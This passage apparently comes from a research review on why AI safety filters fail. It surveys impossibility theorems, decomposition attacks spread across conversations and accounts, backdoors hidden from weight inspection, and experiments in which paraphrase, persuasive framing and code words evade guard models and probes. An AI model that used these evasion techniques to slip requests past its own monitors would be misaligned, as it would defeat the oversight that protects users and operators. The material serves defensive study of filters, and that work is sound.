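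Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't determine how often errors occur. The infinitely many misjudged texts may be ones nobody will ever write. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. A finite set of texts accounts for nearly all use, so the filter can pass the permitted texts in that set and block everything else. The proof gives no general way to work out which texts in the set are permitted, so it doesn't show how to build the filter, but it does show that undecidability sets no minimum for the average error.

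Attackers don't follow the usual pattern of use, however. Suppose a share α of uses comes from attackers, each attempt gets a forbidden answer past the filter with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least

α × σ × λ

If one use in 10,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs $10 million, the expected loss is $100 per use, no matter how rarely the filter errs on ordinary traffic. This is a reason to test filters against attackers, but it doesn't follow from undecidability, because the same calculation applies to policies that an algorithm can decide.

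Real models stop at a maximum length, so their set of possible outputs is finite. A filter could in principle look up each output in a table of correct verdicts, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply. The table would be too large to build, since a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that tools make the system virtually unbounded anyway, because a language model with an external memory can in principle carry out any computation. But Amer and colleagues point out that a system that can compute anything may still be unable to output every text that the impossibility proof needs.

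Operators of AI agents can avoid part of the problem by checking actions instead of program text. A monitor that intercepts every action can stop exactly those on a forbidden list, without predicting what the program will do. This doesn't help when the harm is in the text itself, because the monitor must then judge the text before the user receives it.

Glukhov and colleagues make a separate argument about outputs of limited length. It assumes that a model can put its answer into any code the user describes, that an encoded harmful answer is just as harmful to someone who can decode it, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can read. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a harmful one in code, so a filter that must block every possibly harmful answer has to block everything or nothing. The lookup table avoids this conclusion only because it treats each text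 as forbidden or permitted regardless of who reads it.

This argument has little force against a filter that tolerates some error, because very few answers that read like weather forecasts hide a coded message. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that it covers only filters that check the answer alone. An exchange classifier also checks the request, which may contain the instructions for the code. The model must also apply the code correctly, so a more complex code can make the answer unreadable to the attacker.

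### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

A user can also request the parts of something harmful in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. For instance, a harmful program may consist of functions that all have ordinary uses. If a filter checks each conversation alone, even a classifier that judges meaning perfectly would find nothing to block. In the extreme case, a model with only two permitted answers could transmit any text, one binary digit per conversation.

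*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone. In its minimal example, two capabilities together unlock a third, forbidden one, and each agent has only one of the first two. An operator who checks every component separately therefore has no guarantee that the whole system is safe.

The user has to supply the plan for fitting the parts together, which limits the danger. A model that outputs single letters gives the user no new information, because anyone who can put them in the right order already knows the text. The parts matter only if they contain information that the user lacks.

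Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure that information. Let p₀ be the probability that an attacker assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

If the attacker's chance of picking the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the score is about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the attacker is still very unlikely to pick the right answer.

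They tested the idea on biology and chemistry questions that the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. One attacking model split the biology questions into innocent-looking parts and averaged a leakage of 0.95, with 0.34 flags per attempt. With a conventional jailbreaking method, the same model averaged 0.43, with 1.15 flags per attempt. Splitting also did better in the other three comparisons, although one of those differences was not statistically significant.

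An operator can guarantee a limit on leakage, but at a high price. If each answer leaks at most ε and the answers are independent, k answers leak at most kε. The 2024 paper enforces this limit by withholding answers at random and giving the real one with probability

t = ε / (largest possible leakage from one answer)

or always, if this is more than 1. Suppose one answer could leak 0.5, and the operator wants 100 answers to leak no more than 1 in total. Then ε is 0.01 and t is 0.02, so the model would answer only 2% of the questions under this rule, including those from harmless users. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism with such a guarantee limits what harmless users can learn, by an amount that depends on how closely their questions overlap with the forbidden ones.

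An operator can reduce the risk by comparing conversations, but this cannot guarantee that every attack is caught. In the tests of *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a monitor caught almost all attacks that an agent split into steps within one context, but only 20% of those spread over several user accounts. A monitor that tracked activity across accounts caught distributed misuse 30% earlier in the attack than standard monitors. Such a monitor still needs some way to connect the accounts, because the same visible traffic can come from one group that pools its answers or from several unrelated users (*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, 2026).

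### Filters with less computing power than the model

Most filters are much cheaper to run than the models they guard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can be a weakness whatever the filter's design. Their main theorem concerns filters that check requests, and it assumes that:

- the filter uses far less computing time than the model;
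- the filter treats the model as a black box, with no access to its internal workings during use;
- the filter must pass innocent requests, which are highly varied;
- time-lock puzzles exist, which are a cryptographic way to lock a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computing time.

Under these assumptions, for any source of innocent requests, there is a model and a source of harmful requests that the model acts on but the filter cannot distinguish from innocent ones. The filter fails because reading the harmful content takes more computation than it can perform. Cryptographers have good candidates for time-lock puzzles but no proof that they are secure.

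The theorem reported in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) establishes only that some model defeats the filter. The model in the proof is malicious, made to carry out hidden requests. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, state that the theorem does not show that an honestly trained model can be jailbroken. The Quanta article presents the result more broadly, as a limit on every filter-based system.

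Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but they note that seemingly contrived flaws have mattered before. In 2016, attackers exploited one in Ethereum smart contracts to steal more than $60 million. The 2026 version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues), adds that an outside body may have to filter a model it cannot inspect, so its filter should work for every possible model. This is a good reason for an auditor to take the theorem seriously, but it matters less to a company that filters a model it trained itself.

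The theorem also requires a large gap in computing power between the filter and the model. In the lecture's version, the model takes time t, and the theorem covers filters whose running time is far below t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model needed a trillion steps, the filter would have to use far fewer than a million. A guard model with a tenth of the main model's computing power is well outside that range. The 2026 paper therefore goes further than the theorem when it concludes that filtering needs resources comparable to the model's own.

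Checking the answer gives the operator another chance to catch a disguised request, because the answer may be plain even when the request was not. A second theorem by Ball and colleagues, on output filters, holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it assumes that recognising the harm can take far more computation than either can perform. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, and a plainly stated dose of ibuprofen is much closer to that case.

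An activation probe avoids the black-box assumption. Once the model has interpreted a disguised request, its activations may reflect the request's meaning, and the probe can use them without repeating the interpretation. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals.

None of this proves that probes succeed. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that access to internals removes the barrier but leaves the probe's accuracy as the limit, which it measures as

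γ = recall + (share of harmless texts passed) − 1

γ weights missed detections and false positives equally. A probe with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate has almost the same γ as one with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, which few operators could accept.

Someone who tampers with a model could also try to defeat inspection. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies hidden behaviour that even a full view of the network's weights does not reveal. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that behaviour learned from tampered training data lacks this protection if its trigger rule is efficiently learnable and the defender has full access to the model. Neither result shows that an ordinary disguised request would escape a probe on an untampered model.

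Marinov and Fitzgerald attribute a more encouraging theorem, about classifiers that may abstain, to Goldwasser and colleagues (2020). The classifier abstains if it finds two rules that both fit all its training examples but disagree on the new input. If the correct rule is among those it considers, and these are not too complex, it rarely abstains on ordinary inputs. On adversarial inputs, it is very likely to be right or to abstain. A deployed filter could abstain by passing the text to a stronger filter or a person. The theorem does not contradict that of Ball and colleagues, because searching for two such rules may take more computing power than a lightweight filter has.

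### When meaning does not settle intent

Even a filter that interpreted every text correctly would make mistakes. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can send the same question, word for word. A filter that receives only the text must allow both or block both, so it is wrong about one of them.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a question and one of them means harm. Blocking the question avoids helping one attacker but refuses 999 honest people, so it is better only if helping the attacker would do more than 999 times as much damage as refusing one honest user. That is unlikely for most questions but plausible for some about weapons of mass destruction, so an operator may knowingly block such questions even though almost everyone who asks them is honest. Refusals can also make people less safe because, as Amer and colleagues argue, withholding information can keep them from recognising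 a danger or finding a remedy.

Wording sometimes gives clues to intent. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that training classifiers to identify the user's intent improves their safety verdicts. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) provides matched benign, dual-use and malicious requests for the same task that differ only in how the intent is framed. But the user supplies these clues, and an attacker can leave them out or pose as a researcher.

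Relying on such clues also means that rewording a request can change the verdict. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 model for exactly the same technical information. The model, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the neutral-sounding prompt in full and refused the blunter one.

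Yuan and colleagues propose judging the answer instead of the user's intent. Their training method gives each answer a reward of

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the rules might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of zero. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model thus learns to share what is safe for anyone to know. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on openly malicious ones.

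An output filter could follow the same principle by blocking only answers that would make harm materially easier. The filter would then not have to guess who is asking, although OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal when a user openly states a harmful aim. But a researcher who needs the withheld details would still get the same partial answer as an attacker.

To treat a researcher and an attacker differently when they ask the same question, the operator needs information from outside the text. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring, which are standard tools in computer security. Suppose an operator verifies vaccine researchers, and only one in 100,000 verified users means harm. Blocking their question would then be worthwhile only if helping an attacker did more than 99,999 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal, compared with 999 times if one user in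 1,000 meant harm. The operator would also need identity checks to keep attackers from obtaining verified accounts, since a text filter can't do this.

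## Experiments on paraphrase

Researchers have mostly tested the effect of paraphrase on guard models and activation probes, and only occasionally on word lists.

### Word lists and synonyms

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a filter of eight regular expressions that matched phrases from well-known jailbreaks and from attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. A language model wrote five paraphrases of each of 60 attack prompts. The filter blocked 4 of the 20 original jailbreak prompts (20%) and 5 of their 100 paraphrases (5%). It also blocked 2 of the 8 prompts that tried to extract hidden instructions, but none of their 40 paraphrases.

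The experiment's design partly caused this result, because Maiorano instructed the language model to avoid the original trigger words. An attacker would do the same, but people who reword a request without thinking about the filter might keep some of those words. The test was also small, and its p-value of 0.04 for the jailbreak prompts treats the 100 paraphrases as independent, although they came from only 20 prompts, with five paraphrases of each. The list had already missed 16 of those 20 originals, so its recall could not fall much further.

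In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) compared a word list with meaning-level filters on the same texts, though these were prompts for image generators. Their own filter combines the two approaches. It keeps a list of banned concepts, such as "murder", but compares the embedding of each concept with that of the prompt, so a prompt can match without containing the word. They trained it on pairs like "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed", which differ only in the banned concept. The operator can add a concept to the list without retraining the filter.

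A language model replaced the banned concept in each harmful prompt with a synonym. The word list's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 54.9%, and the embedding filter's fell from 86.8% to 82.8%. The harmless half of the prompts in each test did not change, so the whole drop comes from the harmful half. The word list therefore lost about 51 percentage points of recall, and the embedding filter lost 8, provided its threshold did not change. This test is about as hard as one can be for a word list, since every rewrite replaces the word on the list.

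The two most detailed experiments on chatbot filters, by Pinneri and Louizos and by Mishra and colleagues, did not include a plain keyword list, so there is still no direct comparison of a keyword filter with a guard model on the same paraphrased chatbot requests. Mishra and colleagues did test a TF-IDF classifier, which uses learned word weights and is the nearest substitute.

### How often guard models change their verdict

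Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased answers rather than requests. They used a 4-billion-parameter language model to answer prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. The same model then paraphrased each answer and discarded any paraphrase it judged to have a different meaning. Six open guard models scored the results: a larger and a smaller version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Scores range from 0 (certainly unsafe) to 1 (certainly safe), and the verdict changes at 0.5.

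The flip rate is the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase received the opposite verdict. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for three bands, according to the score of the original answer:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
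| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are expected, because a small change in score is enough to cross 0.5. The results in the first column look much worse, because for a typical guard model, about half the answers it confidently called unsafe had a paraphrase it called safe.

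However, that column is probably based on very few answers. The paper gives no counts, but 5 flips among 14 answers would match the 35.71% for Granite Guardian 2B, 17 among 32 the 53.12% for ShieldGemma 2B, and 3 among 4 the 75% for Llama Guard 3 1B. Multiples such as 10 among 28 fit equally well, so the true counts may be larger. With 14 answers, one flip more or less would change the rate by 7 points. The safe band must be far bigger, because a single flip is 0.06% only in a group of more than 1,500 answers.

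The rule that one flip is enough also raises the rates. If each of n paraphrases flips with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 2% and independent flips, a set of 5 paraphrases has a 10% chance of at least one flip, and a set of 15 has a 26% chance. Real paraphrases of one answer are not independent, so the flip rate alone is not enough to calculate the share of paraphrases that flip. For sets of 15, a flip rate of 50% could mean that 3.3% of all paraphrases flip (one in each of half the sets) or that as many as 50% do (all 15 in half the sets).

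The "any flip" rate is the relevant measure for an attacker who can try 15 wordings, since only one has to work. It overstates the risk from someone who rewords a text once, and it is a different measure from the paraphrase gap.

The measure compares a guard model's verdicts with each other, not with a human label, so a flip from unsafe to safe does not always mean that the guard missed something harmful. If the scores contain some random error, a few of the well over a thousand harmless answers will score low by chance and land in the unsafe band. Most of their paraphrases will score as safe, and the measure will count flips even though the original verdict was the mistake.

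Some flips may also be correct because the paraphrase changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested the model that screened the paraphrases on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At its basic setting, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough by those ratings. A much stricter setting raised this to 92% but rejected more than nine in ten of the genuine matches. The share of accepted pairs that really match is probably higher for sentences written as paraphrases than for arbitrary pairs, but errors remain. One published example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorised people in. Llama Guard 3 8B scored the first 0.21 and the second 0.90.

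The paper's hand-written paraphrases avoid this problem. They include about 15 to 18 ways of declining to answer, which the guard models scored as answers to many prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average score of 0.98, but with at least one prompt the score fell almost to zero, while the score of a plainer refusal stayed close to 1. Developers instruct these guard models to assess only the answer, and changing the subject is harmless whatever the user asked, so at least some of the instability is real.

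### Training a guard on sets of paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard model to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. The method needs no human labels, because it derives the target from the guard model's own scores:

1. The guard model scores every paraphrase in a set. The method converts the scores to log-odds, which spreads out those near 0 and 1.
2. The method measures whether the scores have a long tail on one side. If Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the sorted list, the skewness is (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).
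3. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is slightly below the middle, for example at the 40th.
4. Training adjusts a small number of added weights to reduce the average distance between the scores and the target.

An invented example shows why a plain average can fail. Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful answer score 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95, and the guard model correctly calls the first three unsafe but wrongly calls the last two safe. The mean is 0.54, so training towards it would make the verdicts consistent by making the model call all five safe. Because the skewness is positive, the method instead trains towards the 25th percentile, 0.25, which pulls the two high scores down.

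In the experiments, training towards the mean often produced the lowest flip rates, but it pushed scores upwards until some guard models no longer confidently classified any test answer as unsafe. Accuracy fell slightly on BeaverTails, a set of answers with human safety labels, and training towards the median had a similar effect. With the skew-aware target, accuracy rose in five of the six guard models, by 1.6 percentage points on average across all six.

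The skew-aware target is not always cautious, though. When most paraphrases of an answer score as safe and a few score as unsafe, the target moves up towards the majority. If the few low scores were correct, training removes them, and the method cannot detect the error without labels.

After training, the average flip rate fell from 36.1% to 14.9%, with averages for individual guard models ranging from 6.5% to 24.7%. These figures weight the three bands equally, although the safe band has far more answers than the unsafe one. The averages can also fall without a change in any verdict. Dividing all log-odds by the same constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, moves answers from one band to another but never across 0.5. For ShieldGemma 9B, this correction alone cut the average flip rate from 29.8% to 1.1%.

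Pinneri and Louizos also report flip rates with the answers divided only at 0.5, which avoids this problem. Among answers that a guard model classified as unsafe, between 59% and 80% had at least one paraphrase with the opposite verdict before training, and between 34% and 65% did afterwards. This is an improvement, but it leaves far more flips than the 58% reduction implies. Among answers classified as safe, the rate rose after training in five of the six guard models, for example from 0.8% to 3.6% in ShieldGemma 2B. Because there were many more safe answers, the total number of flips may have increased in some of these models.

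ShieldGemma 2B had the lowest average flip rate after training, 6.5%, but it classified only 49% of the BeaverTails answers correctly.

To test whether the gains from training carry over to unfamiliar wording, Pinneri and Louizos had answers rewritten as Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which appeared in the training data. They conclude that the gains generalise. This is true of the confidently unsafe band, where the flip rate fell in all six guard models, in one case from 85% to 27%. But the flip rate rose in 4 of the 18 combinations of guard model and band, including the safe band in three models. In Granite Guardian 8B, the rate for safe answers rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Rates in the ambiguous band remained between 56% and 82%, so the guard models' verdicts still depended heavily on wording.

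Karne used human-sourced labels instead, so the training data showed which verdict was right as well as that it should stay the same. The experiment used the guard model Qwen3Guard and harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions. The main measure was recall on new indirect requests that the guarded model would answer, with the threshold reset each time to flag 1% of ordinary requests:

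| Training data | Recall on indirect harmful requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests in all three versions | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three versions | 89% | 1.1% |

When only harmful requests appeared in indirect wording (third row), the guard model learned to treat indirectness itself as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three versions removed most of the resulting false alarms and kept most of the recall, but false alarms on harmless requests with alarming words still rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Even so, Karne got a larger gain from reworded examples with both labels than Pinneri and Louizos got from consistency training, although the two studies measured different things.

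### Reworded requests at a matched false-alarm rate

Mishra and colleagues tested whether filters that use a model's activations handle rewording better than filters that use only the text. Their test set had 1,712 harmful requests. Of these, 662 had surface changes in wording, made through slang, dialect, technical terms, misspellings or a switch to question form. Another 750 added an argument that made the request sound legitimate, and 300 used jailbreak tactics. Only the first group is strictly paraphrase, because the others add new material. The 536 harmless requests were also difficult, because 300 used the same jailbreak tactics and 236 contained words that sounded violent or criminal.

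Mishra and colleagues measured a filter against 15 open models. For each model, they set the threshold so that the filter flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused. They then compared how many harmful requests the filter flagged and the model refused.

Llama-3-8B refused 15.5% of the harmless requests, or about 83 of 536, and 63.7% of the harmful ones. With its threshold set to give the same number of false alarms, the filter Latent Guard caught 34.1% of the harmful requests. The median refusal rates across the models were 4.5% for harmless requests and 32.1% for harmful ones. For a typical model, the threshold depended on only about 24 harmless requests, so a few unusual ones could shift it. Because all the harmless requests were difficult, recall was also lower than it would be with a threshold set on ordinary traffic.

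Zhao and colleagues proposed this Latent Guard in 2025, and it is unrelated to the image filter of the same name. It resembles an embedding filter based on means, but uses the guarded model's activations. At each layer, it takes the request's cosine similarity to the average harmful request minus its similarity to the average harmless one, then averages these differences over all layers. The study's 38 "readers" were versions of Latent Guard, probes and related methods. They differed in their training data and in whether they used activations from the end of the request or from just before the reply.

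The main results below are for readers at the end of the request, and the figures are medians over the 15 models. The first six filters trained on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples.

| Filter | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| TF-IDF word classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 0.79 | 32.7% |
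| Small neural network on activations | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Small neural network on embeddings | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, without extra training | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

All these filters did very well on new requests from the same sources as the training data. Even the TF-IDF classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.96, and the readers and Llama Guard 3 were almost perfect. A developer who tested only on such requests would have had no warning of the results in the table.

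The original Latent Guard, which uses only 100 examples of each class, had a median AUROC of 0.62, and the TF-IDF classifier ranked requests better in all 15 models. The classifier had 20 times as many examples, but the table shows that Latent Guard gained little from the same number. The classifier's better ranking would help little in practice, because at the matched false-alarm rate it caught 23.9% of harmful requests and the original Latent Guard caught 22.5%. Its advantage came mostly at looser thresholds, where both would block more harmless requests.

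The probes did better than the TF-IDF classifier but roughly tied with classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, so access to the model's internals added little here beyond what a small separate embedding model provides. The exception was persuasive framing, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's, a clear advantage in all 15 models. The probe needed 2,000 examples of each class to achieve this.

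Just before the reply, where activations track whether the model will refuse, the original Latent Guard caught 43.9% of harmful requests, compared with 22.5% at the end of the request. To measure how closely a reader follows its own model's refusals, Mishra and colleagues examined requests that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, let π(A) be the probability that A's reader scores a request A refused above one A answered, and define π(B) in the same way for B. The test statistic is

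Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

Each request that A refused is one that B answered, so if both readers gave every request the same score, π(B) would equal 1 − π(A) and Π would be zero. On the reworded requests, Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.05 when measured at the end of the request and 0.42 when measured just before the reply.

Part of the later reader's advantage over the model's refusals came from how the study counted refusals. The software searched for standard refusal phrases, so it missed refusals that were worded differently. When an outside language model checked 135 replies that the software had counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or toned-down answers, or refusals without a standard phrase. Correcting these labels would raise the refusals' score and make the filters look worse by comparison.

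Llama Guard 3 caught more harmful requests than the models' own refusals did for nine of the 15 models, and fewer for two. At its normal threshold, however, it flagged only 11% of the persuasively framed requests whose plain versions it had flagged. The framing lowered the scores of harmful requests, but they still tended to score higher than harmless ones, and AUROC fell by at most 0.03 for each type of rewording.

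Mishra and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a request meets a written definition of harm. It had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 66.8% of harmful requests at the matched rate, far more than any other filter in the study. Its developer has not disclosed the model's size or training data, so it is not known why it did better. When the requests it had caught in plain form were reworded with persuasive framing, it missed 46% of them.

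### The gap for each kind of filter

AUROC and flip rates do not give the paraphrase gap directly. Karne's recall figures do, for guard models and probes at a false-positive rate of 1%. The blunt and direct versions of the 647 harmful requests both state the aim plainly, so the step between them is the closest to ordinary paraphrase:

| Filter | Recall, blunt version | Recall, direct version | Gap in points |
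|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 77% | 17 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 11 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 89% | 10 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 74% | 2 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 79% | 15 |
| Probe that weights tokens by relevance | 99% | 94% | 5 |
| Latent Guard (Zhao and colleagues) | 87% | 72% | 15 |

The gap for these filters is therefore 2 to 17 points when the harmful aim remains explicit. As a group, probes do no better than guard models. gpt-oss-safeguard has the smallest gap, but it also has the lowest recall on the blunt versions, so its stability does not make it the best filter. Human annotators could not always tell the blunt version from the direct one, which suggests that the wording often changed only slightly. The gap may well be larger when the wording changes more.

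The gap was about 51 points for the word list that Liu and colleagues tested and 8 for their embedding filter. The word list in Maiorano's test lost 15 points, but that was three quarters of the little it had caught before the rewording. These tests used different texts from Karne's, so the figures allow only a rough comparison of the kinds of filter. A word list's gap also has no natural limit, because it depends on how many of the listed words the rewording keeps.

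Meaning-level filters miss far more requests when the rewording hides or justifies the aim. Llama Guard 3's recall dropped to 15% on Karne's indirect versions, which are closer to euphemism. A lower threshold would catch some of these requests, but similar wording can also make harmless requests look suspicious. Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on plain harmless requests, at a median false-positive rate of 1%. At those thresholds, Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of the difficult harmless requests, and a linear probe flagged 35%.

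## Experiments on euphemism, encoding and translation

A paraphrase uses words that most readers of the language already know. To understand a euphemism, an encoding or a translation, readers have to know a convention, apply a rule or understand another language. Text in these forms can get past a filter, but the person or model it is meant for may also fail to understand it.

### Code words and legibility

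Social media users often alter or replace words to get past moderation software while staying clear to other people, a practice called algospeak. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) measures how well this works, using 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. GPT-4o picked the six words in each sentence that contributed most to its classification of the sentence as misinformation. A researcher then altered words, starting with the most influential, until roughly 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the sentence had changed.

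The researcher used seven strategies: respelling a word as a non-word, respelling it as another real word, spelling it by sound, abbreviating it, replacing it with emoji, paraphrasing it, and using a code word, an existing word with a new, private meaning. The researcher applied each strategy at five levels to 20 sentences, producing 700 altered sentences.

Seven language models then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation. In a separate test, the same models tried to restore the original words. No people took part, so the models stood in for both human readers and filters.

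For each model and strategy, Fillies and colleagues fitted a logistic curve:

D(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(d − d₀)))

D(d) is the share of sentences that the model still detects after d words have changed, d₀ is the number of changed words at which detection falls to half, and k sets how steeply it falls. With code words, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had a k of 1.48 and a d₀ of 2.7. On this curve, the model detects 93% of sentences with one code word, 74% with two and 13% with four. With paraphrased words, d₀ was higher, at 4.4.

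The figure for code words is uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper gives 3.7 for this model instead of 2.7. The ranking is more certain, because code words had the lowest threshold of the seven strategies in every model. In the other six models, the threshold was between 1.7 and 2.7.

Code words also made the text very hard to read. GPT-4o-mini restored 40% of the originals when a sentence contained one code word, and the fitted curve fell to half at 0.85 code words per sentence. Words that roughly kept their original spelling or sound stayed legible to this model at every level, but they hid little. The model flagged more than 80% of the sentences whose words had been respelled as non-words, even at the highest level.

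Paraphrase seems to break this pattern, since its legibility fell to half even sooner, at 0.76 words, but the test understates how legible paraphrases are. It counted a word as understood only if the model restored the original almost letter for letter, and a reader can understand "physician" without guessing that the original word was "doctor". A failure to restore a code word is more likely to be a failure to understand it.

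Fillies and colleagues describe the evader's aim as making this product as large as possible:

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

U(d) is the share of readers who understand the text. With one code word, U is about 0.40 and D is about 0.93, so U(1 − D) is only 0.03. More code words reduce D, but the fitted value of U falls below 0.01 at two. For readers who don't know the code, almost no number of code words keeps the message both hidden and clear.

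Fillies and colleagues expect legibility to fall more slowly among readers who share a code and common references, but they did not test this. Every sentence in their set was misinformation, so the experiment could not measure how often the models would flag harmless sentences with odd wording.

A disguised request is useful to its sender only if the guarded model can interpret it, and even then the disguise may make the answer worse. The filter is at a disadvantage when the guarded model is more capable or has more context than the filter. This can happen when a small guard protects a large model, or when the user explains a code early in the conversation and the filter checks only the latest message.

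### Coded language in real posts

Two benchmarks from 2026 use codes that people invented for their own use. For *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected 7,744 Chinese-language reviews from Google Maps, 900 of which contain coded language. The title refers to a code based on sound, since the Chinese for "not tasty", said quickly, sounds like the characters for "newspaper eat". Customers use such codes to warn other Chinese speakers about a restaurant without the owner noticing.

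Five language models had to find the coded reviews using a definition and examples. Precision in the table is the share of the reviews a model flagged that were actually coded.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 80% |

Precision would be much lower on ordinary reviews, where codes are rare. In an initial sample of 5,391 restaurant reviews, Wan and colleagues found 19 with coded language, or 0.35%. Gemini's figures imply that it flagged about 6% of the uncoded reviews in the benchmark. At that rate, 100,000 ordinary reviews would produce about 320 correct flags and 5,900 false ones, so only one flag in 20 would be right. Actual precision may be higher, because many of the benchmark's uncoded reviews were included only for containing something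 that looked like a code.

In the benchmark, 111 of the 184 distinct coded expressions appear only once, while the most common appears 102 times. A word list could therefore catch the popular codes, but most expressions would be new to it. Wan and colleagues attribute this pattern to the same trade-off between disguise and legibility. A code that is funny and easy to work out spreads widely and stops hiding anything, while an obscure one stays hidden but few people understand it. They found most of the reviews by searching for known codes and adding new ones as they came across them, so the benchmark probably contains too few obscure codes.

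Noticing that a text is coded is easier than working out what it means. Wan and colleagues tested how well models understood reviews by having them predict each review's star rating. GPT-5-mini's mean squared error was 0.52 on ordinary reviews and 0.68 on coded ones. When the researchers replaced the codes with their plain meanings, the error fell to 0.55. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error was 0.67 on ordinary reviews, 1.30 on coded ones and 0.89 on decoded ones. The smaller models' predictions worsened most with the codes and improved most with decoding, but decoding did not help DeepSeek-V3.2.

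Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, compared simpler methods with language models on 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two annotators found coded language in 44.8% of them, so a program that always answered "not coded" would be right 55% of the time. The accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Similarity to known codes, using word embeddings | 52% |
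| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 68% |
| Three language models, with a general instruction | 79% to 82% |
| The same models, with descriptions of 11 kinds of code | 83% to 84% |

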